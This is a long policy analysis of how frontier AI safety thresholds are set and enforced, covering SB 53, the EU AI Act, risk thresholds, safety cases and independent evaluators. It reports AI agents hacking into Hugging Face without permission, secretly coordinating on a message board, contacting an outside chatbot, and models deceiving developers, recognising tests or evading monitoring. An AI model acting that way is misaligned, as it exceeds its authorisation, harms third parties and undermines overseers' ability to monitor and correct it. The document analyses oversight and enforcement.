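The critics' clearest example is Anthropic's March 2025 policy. The company left out persuasion because it didn't understand it well enough, but also promised to make a compelling case that no threat model it had left out posed substantial risk. These positions are very hard to reconcile, because a company that doesn't understand a danger can't show that the danger is small. The criticism is weaker against a framework that claims to cover only some dangers, provided the company doesn't then describe its model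 as safe overall.

Developers have since become more open about their doubts, as Anthropic has about biology and OpenAI has about Astra. But both cases concern dangers already on the companies' lists, so this openness doesn't address the risks those lists omit.

Collman and colleagues want developers to put more numbers on risk. They ask developers to estimate the separate chances of failing to foresee, detect and protect against a dangerous ability, as well as the risk that remains after all safeguards. They say a developer should stop if the risk exceeds the expected benefits. They accept that some of the figures would be guesses, but argue that publishing a guess lets other people challenge it. They point out that NASA publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would halt.

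Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Casper and colleagues, reject probability estimates for artificial general intelligence because there are no past data to calibrate them. Knight would have recognised the problem, since nobody has a record of how often unforeseen AI abilities occur. Two careful teams could produce estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred, with no accepted way to decide between them.

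That makes such a figure a poor legal limit, but it could still be useful. A company that put the chance of missing a dangerous ability at 1% would have to explain why, and one that refused to give a figure would have to explain how it knows that continuing is acceptable. The figure would measure the company's confidence more than the danger, but Collman and colleagues' complaint is about unjustified confidence.

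### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Governments must also decide how much evidence they need before they regulate. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill, and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. That year, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. The investor Martin Casado wanted no new kind of regulation until people understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

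Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is a biased sample of the dangers. Companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what is easy to study, and the industry funds or employs many of them. They report that five of the seventeen researchers behind the 2024 article had industry affiliations that it didn't disclose. Those affiliations are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't refute its argument.

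Casper and colleagues base their main argument on a distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register models, document their security or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited evidence can be a legitimate reason to delay a substantive rule, but not a process rule, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

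Companies may not voluntarily produce evidence of risk. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses against writing down dangers, since an opposing lawyer could later use the documents. They propose fifteen measures, mostly on documentation and oversight, that don't depend on any particular danger. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had nine fully in place and five partly, while the United States and Britain each had only one, a government AI institute. California and New York have since passed their own laws.

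Casper and colleagues support their case by pointing out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries also called for more evidence in order to delay action. These examples show that companies can misuse the demand for evidence. But in both cases the danger turned out to be real, so the examples can't show how often the same demand has prevented a useless or harmful rule.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues reserve their high standard for highly committal policies, and they also call for model registration, testing and incident reporting. Casper and colleagues object mainly that the first article doesn't specify what regulators should do about any of these. The two groups still differ largely on whether governments should make such measures compulsory now.

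Even a process rule needs a trigger to determine which companies must comply. Casper and colleagues defend using thresholds based on computing power or cost. They agree that both can be poor indicators of danger, but argue that if a harmless model exceeds the limit, its developer only has to do some extra paperwork. They call this downside practically negligible, which seems to understate the burden of all fifteen measures together, especially for a small company. Still, that burden is far smaller than the harm of wrongly blocking a model.

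A government can therefore use a measurable trigger to regulate a danger that can't itself be measured. For example, a compute threshold can determine who has to report incidents, including those involving harms that no one predicted. OpenAI's monitoring rule works similarly, with general capability as the trigger.

### Paralysis or discretion

Defenders of measurability have a stronger argument when a rule would stop or restrict a model. Suppose a regulator blocks a release because of a danger that no one can measure. The developer could never prove that the model is safe in every respect, and if it only has to satisfy the regulator, the outcome depends on the regulator's discretion.

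The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the first half of this objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005), a critique of the precautionary principle. He argued that strong versions of the principle are paralysing because inaction also carries risks, so a rule against all risk forbids every option. For instance, delaying an AI model could delay a medical treatment.

Kasirzadeh's proposal largely avoids paralysis. She would apply the precautionary principle to the higher safety levels, where developers would have to show that a suspected severe harm won't occur. They would classify models at a stricter level even when the estimated risk was lower, test them for longer, and release them first in tightly controlled settings and then more widely. Each stage requires limited evidence instead of complete proof. But the objection about discretion remains, because someone still has to decide when the evidence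 is good enough to continue.

Measurable thresholds don't remove discretion. At Anthropic, finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required a pause or slowdown that could have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky writes that there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the company's systems lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he helped run the process. Because the consequence was severe and fixed in advance, discretion shifted from deciding how to respond to judging whether a model had crossed the threshold.

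Anthropic's new policy reduces that pressure by replacing the implied commitment to pause with published safety goals and regular reports on the company's overall risk. Karnofsky expects the company to be more honest when a worrying conclusion doesn't bring a drastic penalty. Williams and Freund see value in this but note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Loosening a strict trigger gives a company less reason to distort its measurements, but may also leave it with no obligation to act when they are bad.

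On balance, a measurability requirement makes most sense for rules that automatically halt or restrict a model, where a mistake has serious consequences and outsiders need a way to contest the decision. It makes little sense as a condition for monitoring a danger, studying it or reporting incidents. OpenAI applies the requirement to both kinds of activity to some extent, because its criterion determines which abilities get regular threshold tests as well as which can stop a release.

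### Has measurement drawn attention away from other dangers?

Critics also claim that measuring some dangers leads people to neglect others. Having many tests for biological risks and few for concentration of power wouldn't prove this. Researchers might have neglected concentration of power anyway, or the biology tests might have attracted extra money and staff without taking any from other work.

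Showing displacement would require evidence that effort on an unmeasured danger fell because effort on a measured one rose. Education researchers have come closer to showing this. After a 2002 US law held schools accountable for test scores in reading and mathematics, many school districts reported in a 2007 Center on Education Policy survey that they had increased time for those subjects and cut it for others. Such a shift can be seen in school timetables because an hour spent on one subject isn't available for another.

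Nobody appears to have shown the same for AI safety. The closest evidence is Karnofsky's account of security at Anthropic. The company's policy led it to concentrate on protecting model weights, partly by limiting how quickly data can leave its systems. He worries that this focus "may have caused us to underinvest" in many smaller improvements that would protect against a wider range of attacks. His account is valuable because he saw the decisions being made, but he gives no figures. He is also discussing priorities within computer security, and he blames the choice of target more than the company's ability to measure it.

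Casper and colleagues cite a study of 100 influential machine learning papers from 2008 to 2019, which found that values related to performance were far more common than user rights or ethical principles. This is evidence of a bias in what researchers care about, but company safety frameworks can't have caused it because they came later.

Researchers at AISI and several universities ran their large persuasion experiments after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework, so the lack of a threshold at one company didn't stop others from studying the subject. It may, however, have affected how much OpenAI spent on it.

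A better test would compare companies over time. Because OpenAI and Google DeepMind made opposite decisions about persuasion in 2025, a researcher could compare the staff and computing time that each devoted to it before and after. But each company chose its own categories, so a change in its priorities could explain both the category and the resources. The European code offers a cleaner comparison because its drafters, not the companies, set the list of risks. They kept manipulation compulsory and made discrimination optional. If signatories then did less work on discrimination and more on manipulation, and companies that hadn't signed didn't change in the same way, that would be good evidence that a compulsory list diverts attention. It wouldn't show that measurability was the cause, since discrimination is among the easier harms to measure.

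## Who can enforce the thresholds that exist today?

The European Commission and California's attorney general can already take legal action against a developer that breaks its safety duties. New York's attorney general will be able to from January 2027. Government testing institutes in Britain and the United States have no such power. As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have fined a developer over a capability threshold, and California's first lawsuit over the AI agent incidents relies mainly on much older laws.

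### The European Commission

The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The office can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). In extreme cases, the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026).

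A case would normally start with a request for information under Article 91 of the Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that if the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. If that evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer under Article 93 to take measures to reduce the risk. A developer that doesn't comply risks a fine.

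The Commission can enforce the Act without proving that a model crossed a tier the developer wrote, even if the developer has signed the Code of Practice. The Act itself requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and a developer could break that duty by setting a tier too high or by leaving one out, as OpenAI's published framework does for manipulation.

However, the Commission needs technical evidence to show that a tier is too high, and developers hold most of that evidence. Three civil society groups point out in an open letter, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, that the most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. The Commission has started to do this by setting up its own secure test environments, etailment reports.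 It can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and a whistleblower tool, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq dates them to 29 August. One set asked about security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding, although Mätzler notes that the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information", which sounds optional. The Act allows fines for ignoring a request about a general-purpose model or giving misleading answers.

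Uuk reports that the Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. No model evaluation, fine or restriction had become public by early December. Four months is a short time for a case of this kind, so the lack of penalties is still weak evidence about whether the Commission will use its stronger powers.

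### What California would have to prove

Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be liable for not publishing or sending a required document, making a prohibited false statement, not reporting an incident, or not complying with its own framework. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* reproduces the penalty clause, which sets a maximum of $1 million per violation and lets only the attorney general sue for it. A California State Assembly analysis records that legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million. The clause covers only companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for a single violation is less than 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue.

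Suppose a company promises extra safeguards for any model that can help novices make a known pathogen, and the attorney general believes it released such a model without them. Going by the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state would have to establish several things:

1. The law covers the company, because of its revenue and the computing power it used to train the model.
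2. The promise was in force at the time. A company may change its framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes a material change, with a justification, within 30 days.
3. The promise meant what the state claims it meant.
4. The model met the condition in the promise. If the framework makes the company's own finding the trigger, the state would have to show that the company made that finding, or that it didn't follow its own procedure for deciding.
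5. The company failed to apply the safeguards.

The state wouldn't have to prove that anyone was harmed. But SB 53 lets companies set their own thresholds, so the state couldn't win merely by showing that a threshold was too high, and a company can reduce its risk of a violation by promising less.

Proving that the model met the condition would often be the hardest part. The trial of novices in a laboratory couldn't establish whether AI doubled their chances of success. A court would face similar uncertainty, and the state would bear the burden of proof. A company's promise to act unless it can rule the ability out would be much easier to enforce, because the attorney general would only have to show that the company's evidence left room for doubt.

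SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about a company's compliance with its framework, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Because this exemption covers only statements, a company that honestly misread its own framework might escape liability for claiming to comply with it and still be liable for not complying.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

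The first public accusation under SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "High" in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that the rating triggered protections against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities.

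OpenAI replied that it needed those protections only if a model also had long-range autonomy. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

Even on OpenAI's reading, someone has to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it didn't, based on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement, but admitted that it has no definitive way to measure this ability. That would help the company in court, since the state would have to prove that the model had an ability nobody can measure well. The clarification could still cause OpenAI trouble, because if it changed what the framework required, SB 53 would treat it as a modification that the company had to publish and justify.

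The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public action had followed by early December. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the law at minimum requires little more than that a company adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. That is roughly right, and the dispute shows that even this minimum can be hard to enforce when the plan is loosely worded.

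### Was the Hugging Face attack a reportable incident?

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

No injuries were reported when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. Most of the definition therefore does not apply, because it requires either catastrophic harm or a death or injury caused by theft of model weights or loss of control. The Assembly's analysis shows that legislators had narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

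The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. OpenAI was testing hacking, so the exclusion probably wouldn't apply to agents secretly coordinating on a message board. But the state would still have to show that the coordination amounted to deceiving OpenAI and that it raised the risk of a catastrophe as the law defines it, so a company could argue in good faith that it had nothing to report.

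Outsiders can't easily check what companies report. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the first official summary, due from January 2027, will be anonymised.

### Why California turned to older laws

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a claim under it can rest on the breach of another statute. SB 53 may therefore play some part in that claim, but press accounts of the complaint don't mention a claim for SB 53's own penalties.

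Neither claim depends on a capability threshold. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models and that it let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. For the nuisance claim, it argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. An SB 53 case would have had to start from OpenAI's promises, and at the "High" level those promises didn't require monitoring during tests.

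The older laws also offer a more useful remedy, an injunction, which the state is seeking. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) quotes Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, who says a judge could order OpenAI to improve its monitoring, and the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement might prevent both. The state also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, each defendant would owe only $200,000, but Californian courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people misled, which could produce a much larger sum.

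The investigation has already produced some information. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but told investigators of more than 80. Not all of these were successful attacks. The complaint also alleges that when an agent contacted an outside chatbot in September, OpenAI detected it within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. OpenAI has emphasised the detection, but the delay in intervening also matters in judging whether its safeguards worked.

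OpenAI says that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has briefed the attorney general's office several times. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state says the company hasn't answered detailed questions. No court has ruled on these claims.

Private plaintiffs have tried a similar approach. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in September under California's anti-hacking and unfair competition laws, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). It wants an injunction against unauthorised access to other people's computers. The group says no AI agent has hacked it, to its knowledge. This may be a problem, because private plaintiffs under the unfair competition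 law normally have to show that they lost money or property. Hugging Face itself indicated that it wouldn't sue. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants SB 53 to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, to catch conduct that could breach a third party's security. This requirement would fill the gap that the July attack exposed. It would also be far easier to enforce than a capability threshold, because the attorney general could check whether the monitoring existed without establishing what the model could do.

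### New York and Illinois

Nobody can enforce New York's RAISE Act before 1 January 2027. When Governor Hochul signed it, her office said the attorney general would be able to sue developers that make false statements or fail to submit required reports. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will assess developers and publish annual reports.

| | European Union | California | New York |
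|---|---|---|---|
| Who can seek a fine | The Commission | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

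The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much stronger. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The attorney general could have argued that a release was too dangerous even if the developer had followed its own framework, and a court would have had broad discretion to decide what "unreasonable" meant. The final version follows California's approach instead, so New York will face most of the same problems of proof.

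Illinois's SB 315 also requires independent audits from 2028. An auditor with access to a company's records could report whether the company had followed its framework, which could help with the part of a case that is hardest for California. Until then, officials in all three states will depend mostly on company documents, whistleblowers and their own investigations.

### Testing by agreement

The government bodies with the most technical expertise have the least legal power. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release with developers' consent. No British law lets it demand access to a model, delay a release or order a company to fix a problem. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, also works through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024, when the centre was called the US AI Safety Institute.

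These tests can still have legal consequences. SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it uses outside assessors, so a company that promises to have an institute test each model and then skips a test could be breaking California law. An institute's findings could also help the Commission or an attorney general show that a company had underestimated a model. But a company can avoid the first risk by not promising the tests, and it can influence what an institute finds by limiting its access to the model.

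A US president can compel some disclosure without a new law. In 2023 Joe Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers of the largest models report their safety test results to the government. A later president can easily revoke such an order, as Donald Trump did in January 2025.

### The White House accord

Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" on 29 September 2026. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* lists the six companies as OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google, and calls the accord a "statement of principles". The accord commits them to "robust internal controls" and, according to the Associated Press, also covers an external auditor and a board committee.

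The accord is voluntary and gives no agency the power to punish a company that ignores it. But if a company falsely told the public that it had the promised controls, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a state could sue it for deception, much as California is now suing OpenAI over its statements about testing. A company that openly abandoned the accord would be harder to pursue. The FTC has opened an industry-wide investigation, although Myrow notes that such investigations can take years.

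### What Congress might add

No federal law yet sets or enforces capability thresholds. One bill would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which would let a court halt a model because of a listed near-term risk.

The two proposals address different weaknesses in the state laws. Audits would give officials evidence that they now have to get from the companies. A power to halt a model would let them act on that evidence before a disaster, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for a fine. Anthropic's approach would also give a developer a hearing before a judge, which partly addresses the worry that officials could block models at their own discretion. But a court could halt a model only for a danger on the list,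 which would leave out slow or unforeseen harms. Much would also depend on the standard of proof, because if the government had to prove that a model had a dangerous ability, it would face the same ambiguity that Anthropic met with its own thresholds.

Federal law could also weaken state enforcement. Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, CBS News reports. Congress can override state laws, though an executive order can't repeal them. Bonta has opposed several federal attempts to override state laws, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and in September he joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general in asking Congress to regulate large AI models immediately.

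Uuk reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and any bill the current Congress hasn't passed by then will lapse. Its supporters would have to reintroduce it and either win over Trump, who opposes slowing AI development, or find the two-thirds majorities needed to override his veto.

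## Could the alternatives be enforced?

A law could base duties on an estimate of the risk, the size of the company, or harm that has already happened, instead of on what a model can do. Whether anyone could enforce such a law depends on what triggers the duties, who has to prove what, and how much an outsider can observe. Its value also depends on whether it covers pathways to harm that current thresholds omit, because a law that covered only biology and hacking would add little.

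### Risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how a limit on risk itself would work. A developer would estimate the likelihood and severity of harm from its model, compare the estimate with the limit, and add safeguards until the estimate fell below it. One advantage is that the same limit, in expected deaths or dollars, can apply to both biology and hacking, whereas capability thresholds for the two may unintentionally tolerate very different amounts of risk.

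Other industries already work this way. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a plant's risk unacceptable if a member of the public's yearly risk of death from it is above 1 in 10,000, and broadly acceptable if it is below 1 in a million. Rules with two limits typically require operators whose risk falls between them to keep reducing it until the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

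AI risk estimates are much less certain. For example, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates how often an individual or a group of up to five people would start an epidemic. Righetti imagines a future AI system that enables an additional 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them write attack plans that experts judge satisfactory. His calculation combines the number of people with the relevant background, the shares of them who could make a virus, could evade detection and would try, the chance that an attack spreads, and the deaths if it does. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters then gave their own estimates.

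| | Yearly chance of an epidemic, before and after the AI help | Expected deaths a year, before and after | 90% interval for deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% → 1.0% | 2,000 → 14,000 | 1,200 to 305,000 |
| Reviewers (median) | 0.1% → 0.6% | 2,000 → 8,000 | 550 to 250,000 |

If a regulator set the limit at 10,000 expected deaths a year, the system would exceed it on Righetti's central estimate but not on the reviewers', even though both assume the same capability. Dividing expected deaths by the probability of an epidemic gives roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic for Righetti and 1.3 million for the reviewers, so they disagree mostly about how likely an epidemic is. Further testing of the model could not settle how many people would attempt an attack.

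These figures leave out safeguards, which a developer would want to count. Safeguards would have to cut deaths by 29% to bring 14,000 below the limit, and by 97% to bring 305,000 below it. A developer could plausibly claim that its filters and monitoring achieve a 29% reduction, but it would have great difficulty proving that they achieve 97%.

A stricter limit would make the verdict clearer. British rules on transporting dangerous substances treat a 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people as unacceptable. Even the low ends of the two ranges for the chance of an epidemic, 0.15% and 0.1%, are at least ten times higher. But Righetti's central estimate *without* the AI help is also at least ten times higher, so the limit would have to apply to the increase that AI causes. Regulators would then have to decide whether to include rivals' models in the baseline. Koessler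 and colleagues warn that if companies can count the risk they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly because it assumes the others will.

The developer would have to produce the risk estimate and could choose inputs that lower it. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that the incentive to do this would produce artificially low figures "with an added veneer of plausibility". They suggest breaking the risk into stages and having different assessors estimate each one, so that nobody can easily steer the total. Regulators could also make their own estimates. They have intelligence about possible attackers that companies lack, though companies know more about what their models can do and how people use them.

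Analysts can also check some risk estimates against past events. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) suggests that if a model of cyber risk predicts ten times the usual damage and real losses don't change, analysts should review the model. This works for cybercrime, which causes losses every year, but is of little use for pandemics, because a decade without an attack is consistent with both sets of estimates above. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk modelling for frontier AI as "nascent" and says the limits of using expert judgement in this field remain underexplored.

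*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends showing decision-makers a family of risk curves, with the level of confidence in each, instead of only a worst case. This is good advice for a board or a minister, but a family of curves may not give a court the yes-or-no answer it needs to decide whether a company broke the law.

Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, mainly by helping to set capability thresholds. They also suggest that crossing a risk threshold could require a company to notify its board or regulator. This weaker duty is easier to enforce, because the regulator would only have to show that the company's own estimate exceeded the threshold and that the company did not report this.

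In principle, a risk threshold can cover any harm. But to keep this manageable, Koessler and colleagues discuss counting only first-order effects, which would exclude harm to workers whom AI displaces. They also consider the case for risk thresholds especially strong where a single event causes large-scale harm. These restrictions are sensible for enforcement, but they again exclude harms that develop slowly.

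### Safety cases

A safety case puts the burden on the developer to show that its system is safe. This duty can start whenever a company wants to train, use or release a model, so it doesn't need a capability test to trigger it. The company may still use such a test in its argument. It could argue that the model can't do something harmful, that monitoring would stop the harm, or that the model lacks access to the systems it would need.

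Britain adopted this approach for offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. An operator must submit a safety case, and the regulator must accept it before the installation can run. Operating without an accepted case is a clear violation, and no one has to prove how dangerous the platform was. The AI companies that write safety cases today, however, mostly approve their own.

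A regulator's approval would help only if the regulator could spot a bad argument. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people, even though it had a safety case. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and missed the dangers in its design. Judging a safety case is harder for AI because nobody has decades of experience with what a sound argument looks like.

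Even a poor safety case leaves something to enforce, because it records what the company claimed, for example that monitors cover every research job. If an inspector later finds an unmonitored job, the company has failed to meet a specific written claim, whether or not the job caused harm.

A safety case could also cover much more than biology and hacking, because the regulator can ask for an argument about any danger. But the argument gets much weaker as the danger becomes more diffuse. For example, a developer can describe how it stops a model from sabotaging its successor, but it can't demonstrate that voters will keep their influence over the economy.

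### What Anthropic put in place of its pause

Anthropic has moved towards arguments of this kind without calling them safety cases. Williams and Freund explain that its earlier policy specified the safeguards for two levels beyond its models' current capabilities. Anthropic described that policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, implying that it would pause if it couldn't provide them. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, dropped that language. For future capabilities, it instead recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely.

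The main reason was competition. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher standards alone. It cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Uncertain test results and a political climate hostile to regulation made it unlikely that governments would step in.

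The pause was always conditional. Williams and Freund point to a footnote in the earlier policy that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They already thought a pause unlikely, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they also see a loss, because breaking the old promise would have attracted public scrutiny, and keeping it would have been a credible warning that the danger was serious. Publishing a report in which the company admits to high risk and defends the release anyway won't have the same effect.

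Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model if no competitor is close to building one, giving it a clear lead, or if every competitor that has one can make a strong argument for its safety. In the second case, Anthropic promises to match them. Both conditions depend on what Anthropic believes about its rivals' unreleased work, so an outsider could almost never show that the company should have delayed.

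Anthropic's new Risk Reports are easier to check. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, requires one every three to six months. Each report must describe the threats, the evidence about the models and the safeguards, then assess the overall risk and explain why the benefits justify it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, must approve the report if the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers already create.

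Anyone can see whether a report appeared on time and covered these subjects. The report's description of the safeguards is a factual claim, although its conclusion is a judgement. Anthropic promises to act consistently with that description or report any changes. At least 200 employees see the unredacted version, so many people could notice a false description.

Anthropic must get an outside review of its reasoning only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the redactions are so extensive that readers can't judge the conclusions for themselves. Anthropic decides whether both conditions apply. It considers the research threshold crossed if AI could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. The review requirement therefore depends on a threshold that Anthropic admits has "proven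 difficult to operationalize".

Since April the Trust has also been able to request a review. Reviewers see everything Anthropic can legally share, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can say they disagree with the risk assessment and criticise the redactions, but they can't stop a release. Anthropic has gone beyond the minimum. In February it said its models didn't yet require external review, but by October METR had carried out several reviews.

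The policy is stronger than most on one excluded danger, that a few people could use an AI company to seize power. It recommends that, once AI can automate research, companies restrict what insiders, "up to and including the company’s CEO", can do with their models. This is only a recommendation, but Anthropic's own plan includes keeping central records of all critical development work and searching them for worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems.

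A regulator may not be able to enforce these alternatives. Anthropic meets its duties under California's SB 53 through its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Breaking a promise in the policy might therefore not violate SB 53 unless the framework contains the same promise. A company that lied about its practices could still face a claim for deception.

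### Audits and embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators could check such promises from inside the company. Models can recognise tests, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two other reasons why testing a finished model isn't enough: a model can cause harm while the company is still using it internally, and the danger depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures. Apollo argues that the causes of the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final model couldn't have caught them.

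Anthropic and OpenAI have started giving independent evaluators access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's evaluators also include SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting company. OpenAI's four assessors include METR, Goodfire and Apollo.

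Anthropic's independence criteria exclude evaluators that hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. METR goes further. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Accenture's independence is less clear. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly and that the two already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody should assess a laboratory while doing other significant business with it.

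Financial auditing has a precedent. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, a 2002 US law barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Accenture may well do honest work, but a similar law could prohibit the arrangement without anyone having to show that it had influenced the findings.

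**Access.** Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison weakens Anthropic's case, saying "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (quoted in Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Large banks have teams of resident examiners who work for a regulator that the banks can't dismiss.

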